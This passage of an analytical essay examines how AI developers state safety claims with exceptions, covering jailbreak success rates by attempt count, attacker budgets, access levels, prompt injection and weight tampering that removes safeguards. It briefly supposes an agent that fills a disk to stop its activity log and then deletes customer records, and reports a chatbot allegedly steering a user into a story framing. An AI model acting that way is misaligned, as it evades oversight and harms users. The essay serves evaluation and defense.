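Each student rated both versions of a case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably made the effect smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues showed each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), so telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is unlikely to be enough.

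Calling a conversation an attack usually makes a claim about what the user intended, and people judge intentions differently when the result is bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable program. Some read that the program would also harm the environment, and others that it would help. In both versions the chairman knows this and says he doesn't care. Among those who read about harm, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe got similar results with a story about a lieutenant who knowingly moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire.

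Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found an even larger difference, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 92.5% saying the help was not. Researchers still disagree about whether these answers are mistakes.

The user who writes "skip the warnings" is a little like the chairman, since both seem not to care about a risk. But the chairman knew what would happen, while the user presumably didn't know that the advice would produce chlorine gas. None of these experiments involved chatbots, so they only suggest how reviewers might behave. The bias could also work against the developer if reviewers were deciding whether the developer had been careful. When they are deciding whether the user was attacking, it could work against the user, and reviewers who work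 for the developer also have a motive to blame the user.

### Exceptions that a system can trigger itself

Blind labelers can classify every case correctly and still miss that the system caused the exception. Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent is safe as long as its activity log is working. The agent fills the disk with temporary files, the log stops, and the agent then deletes a customer's records. Labelers can confirm that the log had stopped even if they don't know what the agent did next, so the exception isn't circular. But the claim doesn't cover the deletion, because the agent caused the log to stop.

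This problem is familiar in reactive synthesis, a field in which researchers write programs that build controllers automatically from a specification. The specification often has the form

A ⇒ G,

where A is a set of assumptions about the controller's surroundings and G is what the controller guarantees. It reads "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". In logic, a statement of this form is true whenever its "if" part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification by making A false, without ever achieving G.

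*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of two rows and three columns. The robots can move between the rows only in the middle column, and they can't share a cell. The controller must make its robot keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. It may assume that the other robot will keep visiting the other two corners, since otherwise that robot could block the middle column for good.

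The robots could take turns, but a synthesis tool called slugs produced a controller that waits for the other robot to leave the lower left corner, then moves its own robot there and keeps it there. The other robot can't return to that corner, so the assumption is false and the controller satisfies its specification, even though its own robot never completes its rounds. This can happen because slugs searches for any strategy that makes the formula true.

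Majumdar and colleagues rule out such strategies by requiring that the other robot can always still fulfill the assumptions. Their algorithm then finds the strategy of taking turns. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) similarly defines an "assumption preserving" system as one that never prevents its environment from fulfilling the assumptions.

To check this, an auditor needs more than a recording of a single run and has to examine what else could have happened. If the other robot never reaches its corner, the recording may not show whether it had no way to get there or just never went.

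Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, use an automatic check to find specifications with this weakness. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. Keep the assumptions A.
2. Replace the guarantees G with a goal that no controller could ever reach.
3. Ask the synthesis tool whether some controller can still satisfy the specification.

If the answer is yes, the controller must be able to make the assumptions false, because it has no other way to succeed. The check shows that some controller could do this, but not whether the one in use does, so Conner and colleagues also examine each finished controller for situations from which it can never reach its real goal.

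A buyer can ask a similar question about a chatbot: if it could never give a safe answer to a dangerous request, could its own behavior still keep the developer's claim true? Suppose the claim is "safe unless the user says the request is for a story". The chatbot could lead some users to say this by offering to help if they are writing a story, much as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine. The exception would then cover its unsafe answers to those users. An exception for long conversations has the same weakness if the chatbot prolongs them with follow-up questions.

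The chatbot's answers can move cases outside the claim by making the exception more common, even if the chatbot has no plan to do this. The developer can prevent it by stating that the claim still covers a case if the chatbot's output helped bring about the exception.

### Attacks defined by intention

A developer could define an attack as a message from someone who intends to make the system misbehave. This definition isn't circular, because it doesn't mention the outcome, but reviewers can't observe intentions. A plumber in a hurry and a prankster collecting bad advice might both type "How do I clear a blocked drain? Skip the warnings." If the chatbot gives both of them the same harmful answer, only the plumber's conversation refutes the safety claim, even though the two transcripts are identical.

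Sometimes a user's messages make the intention fairly clear, as when the user writes "let's see if I can break this" and then tries forty versions of the same question. In a planned test, the testers also know why they wrote each prompt. But in ordinary traffic, labelers often have only one or two messages to judge from. The experiments about the chairman suggest that a definition based on intention is especially likely to drift when reviewers know that harm resulted.

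It is more practical to base the exception on facts that a log can record, such as how often the user tried and what they were able to change, than on the user's intentions. A developer who has to sort thousands of conversations can't hear witnesses about intentions the way a court can.

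## Stating the exception by the attacker's budget

A log can record how many times someone tried to get a harmful answer, so a developer can replace "safe except under attack" with a claim such as "at most 2% of harmful requests succeed within 100 attempts". The exception then covers only attackers who exceed the stated limit. This limit, the attacker's budget, can also be set in hours, money or computation.

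### What a claim about attackers has to specify

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when the success rates of attacks on AI systems can be meaningfully compared. Their answer starts from a threat model, a term from computer security for a description of what attackers want and what they can do. It has three parts:

1. The success criteria, s, determine whether an answer to a harmful request counts as a success for the attacker.
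2. The goal distribution, D, is the range of harmful requests that attackers pursue, together with how often each one occurs.
3. The conditions, C, are the constraints, resources and information under which attackers work.

An attacker's success is the system's failure, so s serves as the safety standard. A safety claim with an exception then has the form "attackers who meet conditions C rarely achieve s on goals drawn from D". Attackers who don't meet C are the exception.

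The exception is circular if the developer defines it by whether the attack succeeds. For example, a developer might exclude "sufficiently determined attackers" and count attackers as sufficiently determined whenever they succeed. A sound exception sets a limit that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as "100 attempts through the ordinary chat window."

A developer can keep C and s separate and still choose the goals badly. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged only one of the ten prompts about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's usage policy. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety, whatever the attacker's budget.

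The budget is only part of C. An attacker can do far more with an hour of access to a model's weights than with an hour in a chat window, so the exception also needs to state the attacker's access level.

### Four units

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Prompts or conversations put to the system | The skill and preparation behind each one |
| Expert hours | Working time of skilled attackers | How skilled they are, and which tools and known attacks they start with |
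| Money | Usually the fees for running the models | The cost of building the tools, and often wages |
| Computation | Arithmetic that the computers perform during the attack | Human ideas, and prompts copied from someone else |

Attempts are the easiest to count from a log, but an attempt can be one typed sentence or the result of a long automated search. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures budgets in computation, which puts both kinds of attempt on the same scale. It plots the share of attacks that have succeeded as a function of the average computation spent so far, and uses the curve to find how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. But an attacker who copies a finished prompt from a forum needs almost no computation, even if finding that prompt took a long search.

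The developer also has to say whether the budget applies to each attacker or to all attackers combined. If 1,000 people make one attempt each, nobody exceeds a limit of 100 attempts, but the total is 1,000. For a harm that requires only one success, such as publishing instructions for a weapon, the total matters more than how many attempts any one person made.

### From one attempt to a thousand

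Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a certain goal succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaging this over all the goals in D gives S(k), the share of goals the attacker achieves within k attempts. The restated safety claim is that S(k) is at most q, for specified values of k and q.

Suppose every attempt on one system has a 0.1% chance of success, whatever the goal. On a second system, attempts succeed 10% of the time for 1% of goals and never for the rest.

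| Attempts per goal | Every goal succeeds 0.1% of the time | 1% of goals succeed 10% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

A test with one attempt per goal can't distinguish these systems. The claim that an attacker achieves at most 2% of goals within 100 attempts is false for the first system and true for the second. A developer who reports only the one-attempt rate omits the information a buyer most needs about persistent attackers, so a budget claim needs to include a curve showing how success grows with effort.

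The second system isn't necessarily better. An attacker whose goal is in the vulnerable 1% will almost certainly achieve it within 100 attempts, and the goals in that 1% might be the most dangerous. The developer should therefore report which goals attackers achieved as well as how many.

For a given one-attempt rate, success grows fastest with repeated attempts if all goals are equally vulnerable, as in the first system. This holds only if an attacker's chances stay the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, so the formula can help interpret measurements but can't replace them.

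### Asking once and asking fifty times

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the number of attempts can distort a comparison. In an earlier study, Huang and colleagues tested a new attack method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, and reported a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established method. But they sampled 392 answers per goal for the new method and scored the most promising one, while they sampled only one answer per goal for the established method. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time.

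Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 to separate the effect of the method from the effect of how success was counted. They used 100 harmful prompts and 49 settings, which differed in how randomly the model chose its words, and collected 49 answers per prompt under each setting. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all settings when scored on one answer, but it succeeded more often as randomness increased when scored on the best of 49.

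The reason is much the same as in the table. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above. The average hardly changed, but the small chances added up over 49 answers. A developer who tested only one answer per prompt would have wrongly concluded that the setting made almost no difference to safety.

They also gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 prompts from the published set, unaltered. With 50 answers per prompt, the judge scored at least one answer as a success for 83% of the prompts. The researchers who wrote the prompts had reported 31% for this model with one answer per prompt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. Most of the other methods stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but asking repeatedly seems to have worked about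 as well as the best attack.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and many of those prompts were harmless, so the 83% doesn't show how dangerous current models are. It is relevant to the exception "safe except under attack", because nobody disguised the prompts and only the number of attempts changed.

Mistakes by the judge add up in the same way. Suppose a system never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers as harmful. If these errors are independent, after 100 attempts at each goal the judge will have flagged at least one answer for about 63% of the goals. A developer who reports how often attacks succeed after many attempts should therefore have people check the flagged answers.

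### Success by number of attempts in recent tests

Some developers now publish results for several attacker budgets in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Many of these results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong prompt injection attacks succeeded against that model, which Anthropic released in late 2025, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows the formula's result for the one-attempt rate.

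| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if every goal were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula's estimate is nearly right at ten attempts but far too high at 100. Some goals were evidently much harder to achieve than others. The one-attempt rate would have overstated the model's safety against a persistent attacker, while the formula would have made the model look almost defenseless.

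The February 2026 system card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, separated the results by setting. VentureBeat reports that when the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The developer therefore has to name the setting as well as the number of attempts, because "safe within 200 attempts" held in the coding test but was badly wrong for the graphical interface.

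OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes the attacker's budget in its definition of success. In one test, automated attackers converse with the model and adapt their strategy to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI ran this test on the model without the filters that protect the public version, so the results describe one layer of protection.

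The same card reports a Gray Swan test with 1,810 prompt injection attacks. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts is compatible with a one-attempt rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, depending on how evenly the vulnerability is spread, so the card also plots results for 1 and 10 attempts.

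In a separate announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% has little in common with the earlier 8.5%, though a reader could easily take them for the same result. If each request counts as one attempt, the failure rate over 15 attempts could be as high as 74% with independent attempts, or it could stay at 8.5%.

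### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across a range of harmful requests rather than just one. A system without one could still be jailbroken on every request, using a different prompt each time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. In each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract forbidden answers about biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes on the first system, because a publicly known weakness was enough. On the second, it took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

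For buyers, this is more useful than a claim that both systems are "safe except under attack", which omits the difference between 10 minutes and a working day. It is also more honest than a claim without an exception, since the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

The time it takes to jailbreak a model on one subject doesn't carry over to others. The Institute found that jailbreaks outside biological misuse were often much easier to find, and that models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the Institute said that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break, and those from others about five hours. If a developer advertises seven hours for biology, but its model can be jailbroken in minutes on fraud, the claim is true but many listeners will misunderstand it.

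Expert hours also can't be converted into computation. Forkast reports that OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time, about 80 years on a single chip, on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Yet the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to Penligent, a security vendor that cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks before release, but the Institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. A developer that stated the budget only as 700,000 processor hours would have badly misled readers about how long a skilled person needed.

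### The price of a jailbreak

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated attackers' budgets in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard*. In July 2026 they tested four leading models with 1,500 attacks built from 67 building blocks. A program combined the blocks at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced tester assembled the other 500.

The goals were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, they first tried every attack on a few requests and dropped those that succeeded on fewer than half.

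| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The figure for the last two models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound on what an attacker using this method would have to spend, and FAR.AI describes it as "not a certificate of safety".

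A claim that a model is safe within some number of attempts also has to describe the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the expert designed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. "Safe within ten attempts" would therefore mean something quite different for these two kinds of attacker.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. They also depend on what counts as success. The announcement says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain", but Timm and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it reached 75% in just one of the five domains. In a human-labeled sample, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3%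 of the unsuccessful ones, so there were probably more jailbreaks than the table shows.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before launch, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's fixes may explain part of the difference. The budgets also differed, since FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, while the Institute's experts could keep working on whatever seemed promising. Both results can be correct if the budgets are stated, but under "safe except under attack" they would look like a contradiction or an excuse.

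### A public challenge to an hours-based claim

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied partly on classifiers, separate programs that detect dangerous requests and keep the model from answering them directly. It supported this with a claim about the attackers' budget. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, a program that invites outsiders to look for flaws, had produced about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which The Hacker News (2026) defines as a prompt or program that removes the safeguards wholesale, though participants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific, simpler tasks. Anthropic also said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, according to Security Point Break (2026).

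The claim is informative, but 1,000 hours is less than it sounds. It averages 36 seconds per attempt, and hours spread across many participants aren't equivalent to one expert working on the problem for six months. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed a little over seven hours with a different system. We can't tell from these numbers how much of the gap is due to the safeguards and how much to the people.

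Soon after the release, a researcher known as Pliny announced a bypass. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the published outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already publicly available. The company added that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't disable the classifiers.

The three-part threat model helps separate two disagreements in this dispute. The first is whether Fable 5 wrote the outputs, which Anthropic's records should settle. The second is about s, or what counts as success. Pliny may have succeeded if any answer that the model should have refused counts, but by Anthropic's account he didn't if success requires dangerous help that people couldn't easily find elsewhere. Neither reply depends on calling the challenge an unusual kind of attack, but the second is fair only if Anthropic had adopted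 the stricter standard before it saw the outputs.

The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. According to Penligent, Anthropic said on June 12 that the government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours on the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic described the government's evidence as a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

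A narrow jailbreak doesn't contradict a claim about universal ones, and Anthropic had used the word "universal" from the start. But the word needs a numerical threshold, such as FAR.AI's requirement that a jailbreak succeed on 75% of the requests in a domain. Without one, a developer could call every jailbreak discovered "narrow", and the claim would be as hard to refute as one with a circular exception. To its credit, Anthropic also reported the two task-specific jailbreaks from the bounty.

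*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". This is again a single rate, which doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give an attacker an even chance of success, but if the same 1% of requests always got through, repeating a blocked request would achieve nothing. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

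### Budgets go out of date

A critic could object that a budget is obsolete almost as soon as a developer publishes it. The UK AI Security Institute's expert spent seven hours discovering an attack, but anyone who receives the finished attack can use it in minutes. The first system in the Institute's comparison took only 10 minutes to break because others had already done the work of discovery. Automation reduces the effort further. In February 2026 the Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

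Part of this objection is about wording. A developer should say whether a budget covers finding an attack or using a known one, and what the attacker knows at the start. "Seven expert hours, starting from techniques published before March" is a claim about finding an attack, and a leaked prompt doesn't make it false. But a company that wants to know what its users could do tomorrow needs the budget for using a known attack, which may be close to zero once a working prompt is public.

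Budgets can also rise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, although researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A new model version can raise some budgets and lower others. Timm and colleagues found that expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the number in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. A budget claim should therefore state the model version as well as the date.

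The rest of the objection is true, but it is a reason to date budgets rather than abandon them. Suppose a developer states in March that attackers using the chat window succeed on at most 2% of a published list of goals within 100 attempts. In June somebody posts a prompt that works on half of the goals on the first try. The claim is now false unless the developer limited it to techniques known in March. With that limit it may still be true, but buyers can see that it no longer describes current attackers. Either way, the developer has to run the test again and publish a new number, whereas a developer who had promised "safe except under attack" could leave the promise unchanged.

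## Stating the exception by the attacker's access

A limit on attempts means little if attackers can retrain the model between attempts. A developer can therefore also state the exception by access level, meaning what an attacker can see or change. For example, the claim "safe for people who can only send prompts" excludes everyone with more access, whether or not they get a harmful answer.

### Six access levels

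NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers of generative AI partly by whether they control the queries, the resources the model reads, the model itself or its training data. Dividing these categories slightly further gives six levels, two of which involve the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine its answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on new examples.

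| Access level | What the person can see | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The model's answers | Their own messages |
| Developer settings | Answers, sometimes with the probability of each word | Also the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), the earlier conversation and how randomly the model picks words |
| Documents and tools | Often nothing | Web pages, emails or tool results that the model reads while working for someone else |
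| Fine-tuning through a provider | Answers from the retrained model | The model's behavior, through training examples that the provider accepts |
| Weights | Everything inside their own copy | Everything inside their own copy, and any filters around it |
| Training data or the developer's systems | Varies | What the model learns, or the code that trains and runs it |

Some levels of access include others. Someone with the weights can also send prompts and write the system prompt. Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify the model has "strictly more power" than one who can only change its input.

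But attackers' access can be only partially ordered, because neither developer settings nor control of documents includes the other. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page can influence a stranger's assistant when it reads the page, but can't write that assistant's system prompt and may never see its answers. A customer with developer settings controls their own conversations completely but can't edit the web page. A model could resist one attacker and fail against the other, so the developer has to test it against both.

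Many researchers use the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access instead, but they don't agree on their meanings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access means having the logs and system prompts but none of the model's internals. "Safe under grey-box access" could therefore be true or false depending on which definition the reader uses. A list of what the attacker can see and change is less ambiguous.

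### Checking access without reading the answer

Access is a good criterion because a person normally has it before the model answers. A provider's records show whether someone used the chat window or the API, whether they wrote the system prompt and whether they ordered fine-tuning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists similar records for a company that runs another developer's model, including usage logs, the document stores the model searches and traces of the tools it called. An investigator could use these records to work out what the user was able to do without reading any of the model's answers.

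The user who asked about a blocked drain and added "skip the warnings" could only send prompts. The answer about bleach therefore refutes the claim "safe for people who can only send prompts", whether the user was in a hurry or trying to provoke an unsafe answer.

However, the records have gaps. A thief using a stolen password looks like an ordinary customer in them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so there may be no records of its use at all. If somebody posts a harmful answer from such a model, the developer can't tell from a log whether that person had altered their copy. Other people can still put the same prompt to the original weights, and if they get the same harmful answer, the developer can't blame it on an alteration.

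A model can also give users access itself, as in the attacks NIST describes where a user gets a model to reveal its system prompt. If the exception covered everyone who had seen the system prompt, the safety claim would no longer cover a user once the model had leaked the prompt to them. The developer should therefore define access by what the developer gave people, not by what they got out of the model.

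### What OpenAI meant by "hack"

OpenAI's "hack", like Musk's "adversarial hacking", raises the question of whether it involved more than ordinary access. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its evidence included passages in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had reproduced its articles. The following February, OpenAI (2024) asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, arguing that nobody can use ChatGPT to serve up Times articles at will "in the ordinary course". According to the motion, as quoted by Newser, the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

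The claim that ChatGPT doesn't reproduce articles unless somebody hacks it is about copying rather than safety, but it has the same form. OpenAI supported the word "hack" with allegations about three different things.

Silicon Republic reports that, according to the motion, the person exploited a bug with "deceptive prompts" and fed ChatGPT portions of the articles. Both can be done with prompts alone, so the bug is a weakness at the prompt level. Pasting part of an article into a message gives the model more information without giving the user more access. In the passages that reporters quoted, OpenAI doesn't allege a stolen password, a break-in to its computers or a change to the model. OpenAI also didn't accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking laws, according to Carrier Management (2024).

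OpenAI alleged that the attacker needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get the results. That number would matter a great deal to a claim about ordinary readers, who won't try nearly that often. But the total is hard to interpret without the number of articles, since 20,000 attempts on 1,000 articles would be only 20 per article.

OpenAI also said that the prompts "blatantly violate" its terms of use. Breaking the terms gives nobody more access, because they only set out what users are allowed to do. Someone who has never read them could type the same prompts and might get the same articles.

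In March 2024, the newspaper replied that it could elicit memorized stories with just the first few words or sentences of its articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). In its brief, the newspaper dismissed the accusation as "grandstanding", IPWatchdog's *New York Times Hits Back at OpenAI’s Hacking Claims* (2024) reports. The newspaper's lawyer Ian Crosby had already said that what OpenAI called hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products" to look for evidence of copying.

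The Times has the better argument about access, because nothing OpenAI alleged required more than prompts. OpenAI may still be right about effort. If the count is right, the newspaper's examples are weak evidence of how often a casual user would come across a copied article. OpenAI could have made this point without the word "hack", for instance by claiming that prompts containing no article text produce a long passage from an article in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts. The Times could have tested that claim, although examples in which the newspaper supplied an article's opening sentences would not have been evidence against it.

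### One model, six claims

Suppose a developer has a published list of harmful goals and gives attackers 100 attempts at each. For one hypothetical model, the claims might look like this:

| Access level | Claim |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Attackers achieve at most 2% of the goals. |
| Developer settings | Attackers achieve at most 5% of the goals. |
| Documents and tools | Attackers achieve at most 4% of the goals with hidden instructions. |
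| Fine-tuning through a provider | Attackers achieve at most 30% of the goals after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 examples. |
| Weights | Attackers achieve at most 60% of the goals after spending up to $100 on computation. |
| Training data or the developer's systems | The developer makes no promise. |

The claims get weaker as access grows, and there is a simple reason for this. Let S(A) be the share of goals that the best attack achieves with access level A and a given budget. If access level B includes everything that A allows, then

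S(A) ≤ S(B),

because an attacker with B can ignore the extra access and use the best attack available with A. A promise of 2% for people with the weights would therefore imply at least as good a result for people with prompts, but not the other way round. The figure for documents doesn't fit into this sequence, since controlling documents neither includes nor requires access to developer settings.

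The last row promises nothing, but it isn't circular, because it excludes everyone who can alter the training data, whatever answers they get.

The developer should also say whether attackers may use other models to prepare. NIST notes that attackers can develop prompts with the weights of an open model and then try them on a closed one. These attackers need only prompt access to the closed model, but they start with much better prompts than someone who has never seen any model's weights.

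### Safeguards that stop prompts but not tampering

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts and tampering on the same models. The researchers applied eight methods for removing biology knowledge with dangerous uses to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or the model's internal activity. The table shows the original model and three of the altered ones, scored on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 25%.

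| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting and tamper attack resistance did about equally well against prompt attacks, so a buyer who saw only those results would miss how much they differed under tampering. The model with representation rerouting regained nearly all its lost knowledge, while the other regained much less. But the more resistant model often struggled to write fluently, so its low score may partly reflect damage from the method. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo even the best of these methods within 16 updates of the weights.

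The original model's results are consistent with the inequality, even though prompts did slightly better than tampering. Someone with the weights can use prompts too, so the best result with weight access is at least 75%. The tampering attacks in this test weren't the best use of that access.

Across these models, fine-tuning attacks were generally more successful than the prompt attacks. A tampering test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, which is useful even to a developer who keeps the weights secret.

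Filters outside the model are an even clearer case. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes them as trivial to disable for anyone who runs the model themselves. The separate classifiers that protect a closed model like Claude Fable 5 may work very well against prompts, but that is no evidence about what would happen if someone obtained the weights.

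In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how harmful an attacker could make an open-weight model without ruining it. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, with up to 40 variations of each attack, and disregarded results in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing they were. The worst result was above 0.74 for every model, including five with special defenses against attacks. The claim "this model refuses harmful requests even from people who have its weights" was therefore badly wrong for all of them.

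### How much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring that knowledge by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text like the documents removed, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

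The filtered models also withstood fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text, which quickly undid a safeguard called circuit breaking. So a customer can remove a safeguard by accident, which an exception for "malicious fine-tuning" would not cover.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous facts if someone put them in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped prevent this. Both defenses failed, separately and together, against an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also gave it the relevant documents. Anyone with the weights can do both. "Withstands 10,000 steps" is therefore a claim about attackers who only fine-tune the model, not about everyone with the weights.

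Ten thousand steps also costs less than it sounds. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker who already had suitable training data and knew how to fine-tune a model could reverse this safeguard for less than $100. In their experiments, they left virus proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein properties. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance for about $80 in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, and for less in smaller ones.

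Stronger methods may make the knowledge more expensive to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a 1-billion-parameter model. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. It isn't clear that this factor would hold for other models or for dangerous biology. Even if it did, multiplying the roughly $50 that Maiwald and colleagues assume for one fine-tuning run by 20 gives only about $1,000.

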